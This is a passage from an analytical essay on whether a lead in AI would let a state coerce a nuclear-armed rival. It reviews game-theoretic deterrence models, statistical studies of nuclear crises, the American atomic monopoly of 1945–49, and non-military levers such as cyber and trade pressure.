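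*Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state could still coerce a nuclear rival with a limited operation, but only if two conditions hold. The operation must be able to succeed within limits on area, targets, force size and time. The state also needs a strong second strike of its own, so that the rival has little reason to use nuclear weapons to reverse a limited defeat. The rival must then choose between escalating and conceding.

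The author expects such opportunities to be rare, because the limits that make an operation safer also make it harder to win. Better AI might help A by letting a small force achieve what used to take a large one. But B can respond by making it riskier to fight even within those limits, for example by adopting a posture that threatens early use of nuclear weapons against a conventional attack.

### The stability-instability paradox

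When both states have a secure second strike, nuclear war is unlikely, so they may be less afraid to fight a conventional war. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox. During the Cold War, it led American strategists to worry that the Soviet Union would feel safe invading Western Europe. The paradox complicates the ceiling claim because it implies that B's secure second strike could make A's conventional threats more credible.

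*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) models the paradox on the assumption that nuclear war starts only if a state chooses it. Either state can start a conventional war, and both then decide simultaneously whether to launch a nuclear first strike. If A could destroy most of B's arsenal by striking first, A would be tempted to do so, and B, expecting this, would want to launch before it lost its weapons. Both states foresee that a conventional war would turn nuclear, so neither starts one. If both have secure second strikes, neither is tempted to strike first, and a state that is unhappy enough with the status quo can fight a conventional war.

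The model also has an equilibrium in which both sides expect any challenge to lead to a nuclear attack, so the status quo never changes. Kroenig and Trager set this aside because nuclear states have often had low-level conflicts with each other.

They then look at pairs of nuclear-armed states from 1950 to 1992, counting each pair once a year. They class a pair as stable if each state could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Stable pairs had a militarized dispute in 10% of years and unstable pairs in 4%. After controlling for distance, trade and other factors, they estimate that stability raises the probability of a dispute about tenfold, from 0.05% to 0.5%.

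The size of this effect is very uncertain, since the 95% range for stable pairs runs from practically zero to 3.4%. The data contain only 46 disputes, and these include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. The ability to reach the other side's cities is also a weak test of second-strike capability, because the weapons might not survive an attack. The results fit the idea that nuclear states sometimes feel safe enough to confront each other, but we can't tell from them whether the stronger side got better terms.

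In Powell's version of the paradox, nuclear war starts by chance rather than by choice. He considers a nuclear balance less stable when each increase in force adds more risk. His 2015 model implies that a less stable balance makes very violent conflict less likely and low-level conflict more likely. Kroenig and Trager acknowledge that instability can increase conventional conflict in models where nuclear war starts by chance, although they expect this to be the exception. The danger may stop the stronger state from pressing its advantage, which can make fighting more attractive to the weaker one.

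This suggests that B could reduce the advantage A gets from an AI lead without catching up. If B makes its forces more accident-prone, or places them where any fighting would endanger them, using force becomes more dangerous for both states. A then has to use less of its strength, and B may even feel freer to provoke A.

### Schram's objection: lopsided wars end sooner

More force may not always bring more risk, because a large enough force might end a war before much has time to go wrong. Schram (2025) bases a different model on this idea in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*. He reasons that evenly matched armies trade victories and defeats, so neither side has a clear reason to stop. The longer they fight, the more chances there are for a false alarm, a misread map, or an attack on communications that the enemy also needs for its nuclear forces. He cites statistical studies in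 which wars between closely matched states last longer, though he notes that this result does not always hold.

A war in his model can end at any moment in one of two ways. It turns nuclear at rate n, which is higher if, for example, the states are prone to accidents, have automated or delegated launch decisions, or are fighting near nuclear bases. It ends conventionally at the rate α/(p(1 − p)), where α sets how quickly conventional wars end in general. At even odds, p(1 − p) is 0.25 and the conventional rate is 4α. At p = 0.95 the rate is about 21α. The probability that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is the nuclear rate as a share of the total:

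n/(n + α/(p(1 − p)))

The average length of the war is 1 divided by that total. When p is above one half, raising it shortens the war and so lowers the nuclear risk. When p is below one half, arming makes the sides more equal, which lengthens the war and raises the risk.

Schram puts this war into a deterrence game. A defender first chooses how much to arm, with more arms costing more. This choice sets p, the defender's chance of winning. A challenger then decides whether to try to take an asset. If it tries, the defender either gives the asset up or fights.

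To deter the challenger, the defender needs enough arms to meet two conditions. It must be willing to fight, or the challenger can simply take the asset. The challenger must also prefer giving up the asset to fighting for it. Write v for the value of the asset to each side, c for each side's cost of fighting per unit of time, and N for each side's cost of a nuclear exchange. Letting these differ between the defender (D) and the challenger (C), the two conditions are

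- the defender will fight if p is at least 1 − αv_D/(c_D + nN_D)
- the challenger will stay away if p is at least αv_C/(c_C + nN_C)

Nuclear risk makes the first condition harder to meet and the second easier. The table below uses invented figures that are the same for both sides, with α and c set to 1 and N set to 10.

| Value of the asset | Nuclear rate (n) | p at which D will fight | p at which C stays away | p needed to deter |
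|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 67% | 33% | 67% |

When both sides value the asset highly, the defender is willing to fight despite the danger of nuclear war, and that danger helps deter the challenger, so the defender can get by with a smaller army. When neither side values it much, the defender might not fight at all, and nuclear risk makes it even less likely to, so it needs a larger army to be credible.

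Schram thinks this could explain why the West relied on nuclear risk to protect West Germany but avoided increasing that risk in Vietnam. With tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam, the United States might have had to send even more troops for the war to seem worth fighting.

A state using AI to defend a distant partner would face the same trade-off. If the partner matters only moderately to the state, nuclear risk can make its threat to intervene less credible, and a higher chance of winning can restore that credibility. In this case, the costs of nuclear war make conventional superiority more necessary for a credible threat.

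Greater nuclear risk always makes war less common in Schram's model. It also gives a defender that prepares to fight a reason to keep the war short. In one of his examples, when some nuclear risk is introduced, a defender that places a lower value on the asset arms less and accepts worse odds, while one that values it more arms more heavily. Both changes shorten the war. Near even odds, other effects can outweigh this incentive, because small changes in strength have little effect on the war's length.

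A defender that cares a lot about the asset can also prove its resolve without fighting, by building a larger army than a less committed state would be willing to pay for. In Powell's brinkmanship, by contrast, raising the risk harms a state only if war breaks out, so a determined state can prove its resolve only by sometimes going to war. If AI lets a state build visible and expensive forces, a rival could learn something from them about the state's resolve as well as its strength. But if AI makes such forces cheap, a less committed state could afford them too, and they would be weaker evidence of resolve.

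Schram's main historical example is Hungary in 1956. In late October, anti-Soviet revolutionaries ousted the communist leadership, and Imre Nagy became prime minister. Soviet leaders first considered negotiating with him but then chose to invade, and 30,000 Soviet troops were surrounding Budapest by 3 November. The revolution was over eight days later. The United States had talked publicly of rolling back Soviet influence in Eastern Europe, by force if necessary, so Western intervention was a real possibility.

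In the model's terms, the Soviet Union was the defender and the West was the challenger. Schram suggests that the danger of a long war turning nuclear gave the Soviet Union a reason to use more force. When Nikita Khrushchev's son later asked why the Americans had not intervened, Khrushchev replied that they may not have had time because it had all happened so fast.

This is consistent with the model but isn't a strong test of it. Schram acknowledges that governments want to crush revolutions quickly whether or not nuclear war is possible, and Khrushchev's remark was about Western reaction time, not accidents. The Soviet Union was also restoring its control over a country it already dominated, so Hungary is weak evidence on whether overwhelming force could make a nuclear rival give something up.

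Schram's other case has a similar limitation. In 2019 India ended the special status of the part of Kashmir it administered and sent in at least 40,000 more soldiers and police, which left Pakistan with few ways to respond. India changed the status of land it already held, but did not make Pakistan give up any territory.

### Could a quick victory get A past the ceiling?

Schram's risk formula is still the strongest formal objection to the ceiling claim. The claim depends on the assumption that AI superiority raises p without changing the costs of war. If lopsided wars are less likely to turn nuclear, then raising p also lowers the expected cost of war, even if B's second strike is completely secure.

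We can compare Schram's formula for r with r* to see how much difference this could make. Schram doesn't make this calculation, and the figures are only illustrative. Let p be A's chance of winning, n be 0.4 and α be 1, with A holding half the issue and k at 0.1 as before.

| A's chance of winning | Nuclear risk of the war | r* if N = 10 | r* if N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.1% | no credible threat | no credible threat |
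| 80% | 6.0% | 1.9% | 0.20% |
| 90% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 0.30% |
| 95% | 1.9% | 3.2% | 0.35% |
| 99% | 0.39% | 3.6% | 0.39% |

With N at 10, A's threat becomes credible once its chance of winning, p, reaches about 92%. At 95%, the war's nuclear risk is 1.9%, well below the 3.2% that A would accept. War is worth 0.65 to A at p = 0.95 and 0.85 at p = 0.99, so if war is optional, raising p by four points gains A 20 points in the settlement. Leverage in this range is about 5, compared with 1 in a world without nuclear weapons.

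With N at 100, A needs to be just over 99% sure of winning. At 95%, the nuclear risk is still 1.9%, and A would accept only 0.35%. No value of N rules the threat out entirely, because the nuclear risk in the formula falls to zero as p approaches 1.

But Schram restricts his model to disputes that are not about survival. The asset matters to both states, but neither would deliberately launch a strategic nuclear attack to keep the other from taking it. The model therefore leaves out a deliberate nuclear attack as a last resort, which is the most obvious thing a state might do if it were about to lose everything. A faster enemy advance would leave less time for accidents, but it would also bring B sooner to the point where it might launch such an attack.

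Even a small chance of deliberate escalation can make A's threat lose credibility. At p = 0.95 and N = 10, this happens if A thinks there is more than a 1.4% chance that B will use nuclear weapons on purpose, on top of the risk of an accident. Even if A were certain to win instantly, with no risk of an accident, a 4% chance of deliberate escalation would be too much.

B might also use nuclear weapons on a small scale before its survival was in question. *Threading the Needle* points out that nuclear states have often threatened to use tactical weapons merely to avoid a major concession. A's own second strike makes such threats less believable, since B would be inviting retaliation, but it deters B less if B's leaders expect to lose their country anyway. Limiting an operation to a small area helps persuade them that they won't, which is one reason the author thinks limited aims reduce the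 danger of deliberate nuclear use.

How A wins also matters. Schram's formula treats n and p as separate, but an AI-enabled offensive might win quickly by disabling the networks that B uses to command its army. If B's nuclear forces depend on the same networks, the attack would raise both n and p. Schram leaves to later research whether a heavier opening blow or faster decisions would make escalation more likely.

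B could itself raise n, for instance by giving local commanders authority to launch. At p = 0.95 and N = 10, raising n from 0.4 to about 0.7 would be enough to make A's threat no longer credible. At p = 0.99, B would have to raise n more than ninefold. B would also face the added danger in every other crisis.

A could try to avoid deliberate escalation by demanding something B can survive without. But N, like every cost in the model, is relative to the stakes, so it grows as the demand shrinks. If A values the damage it would suffer at $100 trillion, N is 10 only if the whole issue is worth $10 trillion to A, and a dispute that large could easily threaten B's existence as an independent state. N is 100 if the issue is worth $1 trillion, and 1,000 if it is a border province worth $100 billion. For the province, with the same n and α, A would have to be about 99.9% sure of winning before it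 could credibly threaten to fight for the rest of the province.

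## Did nuclear superiority win better terms in past crises?

In most of the models, a state gains little from being stronger than a rival that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Past crises are a rough test of this result, because nuclear powers have often confronted rivals with much smaller arsenals. In January 2013 the journal International Organization published two statistical studies of whether nuclear strength helps a state get its way in a crisis, and they reached opposite conclusions.

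### Kroenig's case for the larger arsenal

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, starts from brinkmanship, where the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war prevails. He argues that a larger arsenal should increase that willingness, because a state with more weapons can expect to do better in a nuclear exchange than its opponent and so has somewhat less to lose if a crisis escalates to nuclear war.

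A small reduction in one side's expected losses could change who backs down. In the brinkmanship example above, A had to give way because it would accept a risk of at most 4.5%, while B would accept up to 4.8%. If a larger arsenal cut A's loss in a nuclear exchange from ten times the issue's value to nine, A would accept a risk of up to 5%, and B would have to give way instead. Reducing the harm from retaliation without eliminating it is called damage limitation. Kroenig's argument challenges the ceiling claim because A could gain from modest damage limitation even though B could still do A terrible harm.

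Kroenig tested the idea on 26 confrontations between pairs of nuclear-armed states from 1946 to 2001. He took most outcomes from the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project, a database that records each participant's result in a crisis as a victory, compromise, stalemate or defeat. He counted a victory as success and everything else as failure. His main measure of superiority was which side had more nuclear weapons. Each confrontation appears twice in the data, once from each side, which makes 52 observations.

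The side with more nuclear weapons won a little over half the time, and the side with fewer won about one time in six. The gap remained in a statistical model that accounted for conventional strength, second-strike capability and the stakes. If superiority made no difference, an association at least this strong would appear by chance about three times in a thousand (a p-value of 0.003).

### How fragile is the result?

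Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reran Kroenig's analysis in *Survivability not Superiority* (2013), a draft replication from Harvard. Each confrontation has two entries, one for each side, and they are not independent because one side's victory rules out the other's. Kroenig grouped the entries to allow for this, but mistakenly used 17 groups instead of 26. Correcting the error made the estimate about 43% less precise and raised the p-value to 0.039. A further adjustment for the small number of groups raised it to 0.072, above the 5% threshold Kroenig had used.

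The 5% threshold is arbitrary, and a p-value of 0.072 is still some evidence for his view. The bigger worry is how much the result depends on single crises. Even with the more lenient of the two corrections, leaving out the 1979 Afghanistan crisis raised the p-value above 5%, as did leaving out Britain and France. Both countries were American allies, so it is hard to treat their crises and arsenals as separate from those of the United States.

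Higgins and colleagues also disputed some of the data. France, for example, had tested a bomb by the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961 but had no arsenal, and the CIA thought Israel had no nuclear weapons during the Six Day War of 1967. They proposed seven changes and tested how confident one would have to be in them for Kroenig's finding to disappear. For each level of confidence, they generated 200 versions of the dataset, adopting each change with that probability. At only about 5% confidence, the finding was no longer statistically significant even at the looser 10% threshold. But it was already close to that threshold before they changed anything, so this result is less damaging than it sounds.

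A deeper problem is the lack of comparable cases. In every confrontation except the crises over Angola and Afghanistan, the side with more nuclear weapons was also stronger conventionally. The data contain no conventionally superior democracy with the smaller nuclear arsenal, so any estimate of how such a state would have fared is an extrapolation. When Higgins and colleagues replaced a sliding scale of conventional strength with a simple measure of which side was stronger, the p-value for nuclear superiority rose to 0.38. An AI lead might well raise a state's conventional strength without changing its number of warheads, and we can't use these crises to estimate how much bargaining leverage that would provide.

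States with an assured second strike were more likely to win, and this finding was more robust, appearing in almost every version of the analysis. It is roughly what the ceiling claim predicts, since that claim implies that being able to retaliate matters more than having the larger arsenal. But this result comes from the same 26 confrontations, and Higgins and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few.

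### Why nuclear threats so often fail

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) looked at threats instead of crises. They used Sechser's dataset of compellent threats, which demand that another state change something and are backed by a threat of force. Deterrent threats tell the other state not to act. A fuller version of the analysis, in the chapter *Standoffs* of their 2017 book, covers 210 threats from 1918 to 2001. Because some threats came from several states at once, these make up 242 pairings of a challenger with a target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairings. A threat counted as a success only if the target met all the demands and the challenger did not have to use force.

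| What Sechser and Fuhrmann compared | With the nuclear advantage | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate: nuclear and non-nuclear challengers | 20% | 32% |
| Success rate: challengers with a nuclear monopoly over the target, and all others | 16% | 33% |
| Estimated success rate, other factors held constant | 29% | 41% |
| The same, against non-nuclear targets only | 24% | 40% |
| Made a show of force: nuclear and non-nuclear challengers | 78% | 74% |

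Once Sechser and Fuhrmann allow for conventional power, stakes, past conflict and displays of resolve, the difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers is too uncertain for them to conclude that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. The result is similar when they count warheads, when they use only threats made after 1945, and when they let a success include partial compliance or fighting that killed fewer than 100 people on the target's side.

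They argue that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to getting what challengers usually want, which is territory, hostages or a change of policy. A nuclear strike can't rescue hostages, and it might destroy the territory. A challenger could threaten to destroy something else the target values, but carrying out that threat could bring sanctions, isolation and new hostile alliances, and might push other states to get nuclear weapons. Challengers seldom have enough at stake to accept these consequences, because their own survival is rarely in question.

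Britain, for example, could not make Egypt reopen the Suez Canal in 1956, and American threats did not free the hostages in the embassy in Tehran. A challenger could try to get around the problem by raising the risk of accidental war, but Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that leaders dislike giving up control and mostly don't try. Shows of force occurred at nearly equal rates, which fits their argument, though moving troops or ships doesn't necessarily create much nuclear risk.

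These figures are also uncertain. Nuclear challengers succeeded in 10 of 49 cases, and even if all the cases were independent, that record would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 34%. The cases are not independent, because 12 of the failures listed in *Standoffs* come from just five demands that allies made together, such as the demand that Iraq leave Kuwait. Another six are South African demands that neighbouring countries stop supporting the African National Congress. Sechser and Fuhrmann report that counting only the main challenger in each joint threat makes little difference to their results. The data make it hard to believe that nuclear weapons multiply a challenger's chance of success, but they could easily miss a small benefit.

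### Why the two studies disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of cases. Both sides had nuclear weapons in the confrontations Kroenig studied, while most of the targets of nuclear states' threats in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data had none. Only four of the failed threats that *Standoffs* lists were aimed at a nuclear-armed state. The Soviet Union made three of them against China, and the fourth was India's 2001 demand that Pakistan suppress terrorist organizations.

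So the low success rates suggest that nuclear weapons are poor tools of coercion even against states that can't retaliate. They are not direct evidence for the ceiling claim, which is about rivals that can. Kroenig's cases are closer to that situation, but many of them may not involve coercion. According to *Standoffs*, about 85% of the observations in the ICB database contain no coercive threat. One of Kroenig's cases is the Congo hostage crisis of 1964, when American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue civilians from rebels. The database records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the Soviet Union only denounced the rescue.

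The studies also define success differently. Researchers who use the ICB outcomes often count the 1991 Gulf War as an American victory. Sechser and Fuhrmann count it as a failed threat, because Iraq refused to leave Kuwait until a coalition drove it out. Their definition is better for asking what a state can get without fighting.

The two approaches disagree about the 1969 crisis, in which Soviet and Chinese troops fought over Zhenbao, an island in the Ussuri River. The Soviet arsenal was vastly larger, and China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier. The ICB called the crisis a stalemate. Kroenig changed this to a Soviet victory, and Higgins and colleagues note that the only justification he gave was Henry Kissinger's memoirs. *Standoffs* records two failed Soviet demands from that year, that China withdraw from the island and that it join negotiations over the border, although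 China agreed to negotiate after some minor fighting. Higgins and colleagues also note that Chinese troops were allowed to stay on the island after the settlement.

On that reading, an enormous nuclear lead got the Soviet Union some talks but not the territory. This is one of the closest matches to the ceiling claim in either dataset, but it is a single case, and China may not have had a secure second-strike capability at the time.

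The Cuban missile crisis is the best-known case on the other side. It is in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data but not on their list of failures, so it evidently counts among their ten successes. The United States had a large nuclear lead in 1962, but it also had far stronger conventional forces around Cuba, and Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Defining success only as the target's compliance leaves out what the challenger gave in return. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, Beardsley uses the crisis to question whether some of the book's findings depend on an arbitrary choice of which state to call the challenger. The Soviet Union could also be called the challenger, since it had tried to change the situation by sending the missiles.

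Later work has not settled the matter. Kroenig repeated his argument in a 2018 book that combined a statistical model with case studies. According to H-Diplo/ISSF, he meant the book as a direct reply to Robert Jervis, who thought American nuclear strategy was illogical. *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (Logan 2022) still describes the statistical results as conflicting.

States' behavior also suggests, indirectly, that superiority is worth something. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* notes that rational states would have no reason to care about the nuclear balance if a secure second strike made it irrelevant. Yet a number of recent studies find that states have kept trying to cancel out their rivals' advantages and to make their rivals' forces less survivable. This is fair evidence that governments see some benefit in superiority, but the benefit need not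 be in bargaining. A government might spend a lot to lose fewer cities if war broke out.

### Success rates don't measure terms

In a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, a game theorist at the University at Buffalo raises the same objection to both studies. Even with perfect data, they would measure how often states got what they asked for, when we want to know how much they got.

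In the post's example, a strong challenger would end a war holding 80% of some disputed territory, and a weak one would hold 20%. Neither knows how much the defender fears war. The defender is equally likely to regard war as costing it 10% of the territory or only 1%. The table adds the assumption that war would cost the challenger 4%.

| | Strong challenger | Weak challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Share after a war | 80% | 20% |
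| Largest demand that any defender would accept | 81% | 21% |
| Largest demand that a defender with high costs would accept | 90% | 30% |
| Chance that the larger demand succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| Average result of making the larger demand | 83% | 23% |

Both challengers do better on average by making the larger demand, and both succeed half the time. The strong challenger does 60 points better because it uses its strength to demand more, but a researcher who recorded only success and failure would find that strength made no difference.

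The success rate depends instead on how much each challenger fears war. In this example, a challenger makes the larger demand if its losses from war would be worth less than 8% of the territory, and the safer demand if they would be worth more. A strong state whose losses would be worth 10% therefore asks for 81% and always gets it. It succeeds twice as often as a strong state that makes the larger demand, but ends up with slightly less. So if nuclear states fail more often than others, they might be weak bargainers, or they might be secure enough to ask for a lot and risk being refused.

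Sechser and Fuhrmann considered whether nuclear states make demands that are harder to win. They found that 51% of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or the target's leadership, compared with 72% of other states' demands. Many of the nuclear states' failed demands also look modest. In 1968, for example, the United States demanded that North Korea release the captured ship USS Pueblo, and North Korea would have lost little materially by complying. Sechser and Fuhrmann got similar results from a statistical model that estimated both whether a state would make a threat and whether the threat would succeed.

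These checks make it less plausible that excessive demands explain why nuclear states fail, but they don't measure how large a demand is. A demand for a village and a demand for a province both count as territorial. The Duck of Minerva post proposes comparing changes in military strength with changes in who gets what, but acknowledges that nobody has a good measure of the second. Its author suspects that the question can't be answered.

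Data on threats leave out some of the most informative cases. A state may never make a threat it knows won't be believed, and a state that sees it will have to concede may do so before anyone threatens it. To find these cases, we have to look at what a superior state wanted as well as what it formally demanded.

### The American monopoly, 1945–49

For four years after August 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs. Nuclear superiority between great powers has never been more one-sided, since the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

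The United States wanted freely chosen governments in Eastern Europe, and James Byrnes, the secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. But at a conference in London in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, gave no ground on Romania or Bulgaria. That December Stalin agreed to add a few opposition politicians to the two countries' governments, but this did not loosen communist control. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, with inspections inside the Soviet Union, and the Soviets refused.

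The United States did better in two other disputes. Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran past the agreed date in March 1946, then left that spring under American and United Nations pressure. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. Iran had also promised the Soviet Union an oil concession. In the other dispute, Stalin blockaded the western half of Berlin in June 1948 and lifted the blockade the following May. By then an airlift had kept the city supplied for most of a year, which explains his decision more directly than the bomb does.

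The record is thin partly because the United States never clearly tested its nuclear monopoly. *Standoffs* lists no failed American threat from these years. During the Berlin blockade, Truman sent B-29s to Britain. This was the type of bomber that had destroyed Hiroshima, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs.

An ultimatum would also have been hard to back up. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In 1949 an American military study concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and the Soviet army might meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. The costs of war to A, the stronger state, were therefore high even when the Soviet Union had no bomb. Eastern Europe also mattered more to Stalin than to Truman, since Germany had invaded Russia through it twice in 30 years. Stalin also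 had reason to look unimpressed, because giving in once would have invited more demands.

This is consistent with the ceiling claim, which says that superiority must threaten a nuclear rival's second strike to extract much, but doesn't say that such a threat would be enough. It is evidence against assuming that terms would improve sharply once the second strike was gone. The Soviet Union had no second strike then, but its army could still inflict heavy losses on the United States and its allies in a war. A modern nuclear state that lost its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons might have other ways to do the same.

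### A lead larger than any on record

Past nuclear superiority had a weak effect, but a much larger lead could have a larger one. When war is optional, a better chance of winning improves a state's terms only once the state expects more from war than it already holds. Suppose a state holds half the issue and war would cost it 0.4 of the issue's value. Raising its chance of winning from 60% to 90% gains it nothing, but raising it from 90% to 100% gains it a tenth of the issue. If war would cost it 0.6, even certain victory would gain it nothing. A historian who had seen only the increase from 60% to 90% would find no effect in either case, and so couldn't tell whether a larger lead would help.

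Past nuclear leads were also mostly leads in the number of weapons, and even the Soviet Union's very large lead over China did not force China to give up an island. A state far ahead in AI might be able to win a conventional war in days, or find and destroy its rival's hidden weapons. No nuclear state has had either ability against another well-armed nuclear state. In 1949, American planners could not expect a quick victory despite their nuclear monopoly, so the monopoly years don't show what Stalin would have conceded to a state that could expect one.

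## What can an AI lead buy while the rival can still retaliate?

The ceiling claim covers only threats of war. A state can also get things from a rival by cutting off trade, withholding a technology, sabotaging a computer network, or offering to pay. Better AI could strengthen all of these methods, but how much A would gain depends heavily on what it asks for.

### Large demands and small ones

B's nuclear weapons protect it best when A demands something B can't bear to lose. If a nuclear exchange would do $100 trillion of damage to B, then in the brinkmanship model the highest risk of an exchange B would accept rather than concede is roughly the cost of conceding divided by $100 trillion. The figures in the table are invented.

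| What A demands | What conceding would cost B | Highest nuclear risk B would run |
|---|---|---|
| A new government | $50 trillion | 50% |
| A large region | $5 trillion | 5% |
| An uninhabited island | $50 billion | 0.05% |
| A change to a trade rule | $10 billion | 0.01% |

If A demands that B change its government, B can credibly threaten to let the crisis get out of control. B would accept a 50% risk of nuclear war to keep its government, and A would surely accept much less to choose who governs another country. If A demands a change to a trade rule, neither side can credibly make that threat, because the rule is worth little to B and probably about as little to A. Other kinds of pressure can then settle the question. If A could cost B $30 billion by withholding AI services that B's companies rely on, B would change the rule to avoid that loss, but it would not hand over the region.

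Sam Winter-Levy similarly told 80,000 Hours that there is generally a limit to how far a state can coerce a nuclear-armed rival, because pressing it over its territory or its regime's survival risks escalation. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, also expects nuclear weapons to deter challenges to core interests, but notes that great powers care about many other issues, and that nuclear weapons on both sides don't guarantee peace over those.

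As in Sechser's two-round model, B has more reason to resist a small demand if it expects more demands to follow. If A could switch off B's electricity for months, B might see even a demand about a trade rule as a test of whether it must obey A from then on. B would then run a much larger nuclear risk to avoid having to obey. So non-military pressure probably works best when it would hurt B more than the concession would, but wouldn't endanger B as a state.

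### Proxy wars and the edges of deterrence

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) apply a similar distinction to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as highly autonomous AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They argue that AGI's effect on nuclear deterrence matters more than who builds it first. In their view, the winner of the AGI race will not "rule the world" if deterrence survives, and if it doesn't, everyone is in greater danger whoever wins, because states would take extreme risks to keep their ability to strike back.

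Goldstein and Salib think the winner of the AI race could gain a lot even if deterrence survives. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States had too little at stake there to risk a Russian counterstrike. Goldstein and Salib describe a convention against using or threatening to use nuclear weapons in proxy wars, so the side with better conventional forces can generally expect to win. A country with AGI could start such wars with little fear, as long as it did not invade a nuclear rival. If China won the race, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

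This is a version of the stability-instability paradox in which one side has a large conventional advantage. The weakest part of the argument is the claim about who wins proxy wars. As Winter-Levy points out, the United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite clear technological dominance over its opponents. Weisiger adds that each innovation in Ukraine has led to countermeasures, such as jamming and netting against drones. He expects an army built around AGI to lose machines quickly, so how fast factories could replace them would limit what it could do. Russia's behaviour over Ukraine shows that the convention against nuclear threats isn't reliable either.

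Still, A could gain influence in places that B doesn't value enough to risk nuclear war over. These gains would come mostly at the expense of third countries, and B would not have to formally concede anything. But if B lost enough allies and trade routes, it would end up much weaker even with its own territory intact.

### The Russian and North Korean comparisons

Winter-Levy argues that wealth gives a country little leverage over nuclear states. The main evidence is that the United States has little leverage over Russia despite a 15-to-1 advantage in wealth, and that the United States and South Korea have little over North Korea despite a 1,000-to-1 advantage.

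The Russian ratio is slightly high. According to the World Bank, American output in 2024 was about $29 trillion and Russian output about $2.2 trillion, a ratio of roughly 13 to 1. Adjusting for Russia's lower prices cuts the ratio to about 4 to 1, which is probably the better guide to how many soldiers and shells Russia can afford. North Korea doesn't publish reliable accounts, but South Korea's central bank estimates the North's annual income at a little over $30 billion. Combined American and South Korean output is about $31 trillion, so a ratio of 1,000 to 1 is about right.

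It is harder to know how much of this lack of leverage is due to nuclear weapons. North Korea was defying the United States long before it first tested a bomb in 2006. In 1968, for example, it held the crew of the USS Pueblo for 11 months. It also has artillery within range of Seoul and an ally in China, and it trades so little with the United States that Washington has little left to cut off.

A rival that depended more on foreign trade would have more to lose, but it could also retaliate more. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals that American manufacturers need, and by the end of the year China and the United States had both suspended some of their newest trade controls. A lead in AI would protect A from such retaliation only if it helped A find substitutes.

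The two cases also involve demands near the top of the table. The United States has wanted North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons, and Russia to end a war that its leaders treat as vital. Failure on these issues fits the ceiling claim but provides little evidence about smaller demands. Winter-Levy limits his conclusion to issues that the weaker state cares enough about.

As long as B's second strike is secure, an AI lead mostly makes A richer and better armed, so the comparisons are reasonable, if rough. They would fail where they matter most if Pimpale is right that a large AI lead could let the leader disarm its rival.

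### Could cyber or information power bypass nuclear weapons?

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a country might take over others using only AI surveillance and propaganda, without creating a clear moment when a nuclear response would be appropriate. He also worries that an attacker might bet that the defender won't carry out its nuclear threat. He isn't sure that a government would use nuclear weapons against a drone swarm, even one with a good chance of conquering the country, because a swarm might seem less severe than a nuclear attack.

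The bluff seems less worrying than the slow takeover. Conquest is the sort of loss that makes a nuclear threat believable, so an attacker would be taking an enormous gamble by assuming the threat was empty. A slow takeover is harder to deter because it divides one very large loss into many small ones. Suppose B would run a 50% risk of nuclear war to save its government, but A undermines the government in 100 steps that each cost B $500 billion. If B judges each step separately, it will never run more than a 0.5% risk. If B notices the early steps, it could decide to treat them as part of a series.

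Winter-Levy accepts that new technologies might offer a way around nuclear weapons, but he expects deterrence to keep constraining A as long as B can devastate A's cities. He also calls the record of states using sanctions, information operations and cyberattacks to coerce nuclear-armed opponents "extremely mixed, to put it very generously".

Weisiger gives reasons why the record might not improve much. Even a very capable AI has no reliable way into computers that are physically disconnected from other networks. Russia has had every reason to use its full range of cyber weapons against Ukraine, yet it has not disabled Ukrainian society. He also doubts that any message, however well written, could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. People who suspected that a message was enemy propaganda written by AI might only become more nationalistic.

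These replies work better against open coercion than against covert subversion. To coerce B, A has to tell B what would end the pressure, and B can then respond with its own threats. A covert campaign avoids this, but A can't use it to demand anything. The campaign would have to change B's government or public opinion so much that B gave way by choice. There is no clear case of anyone doing this to a major nuclear power, and China would be a difficult target because it censors its internet heavily.

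The record on cyberattacks also mostly predates the AI systems that now matter most. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes its model Claude Mythos Preview as able to find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. After getting access to the model, Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic has an interest in making its models sound important, but if this is right, the company that controls such a model can decide who repairs their software first. A government in that position could offer to help B secure its banks and hospitals, or quietly decline to. This would give it leverage for small and medium-sized demands. An attack on B's nuclear command networks would be different, because it would threaten B's second strike.

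### What if A wants B to give up its AI?

A might most want B to limit or surrender its own AI programme. It isn't obvious where this demand belongs in the table.

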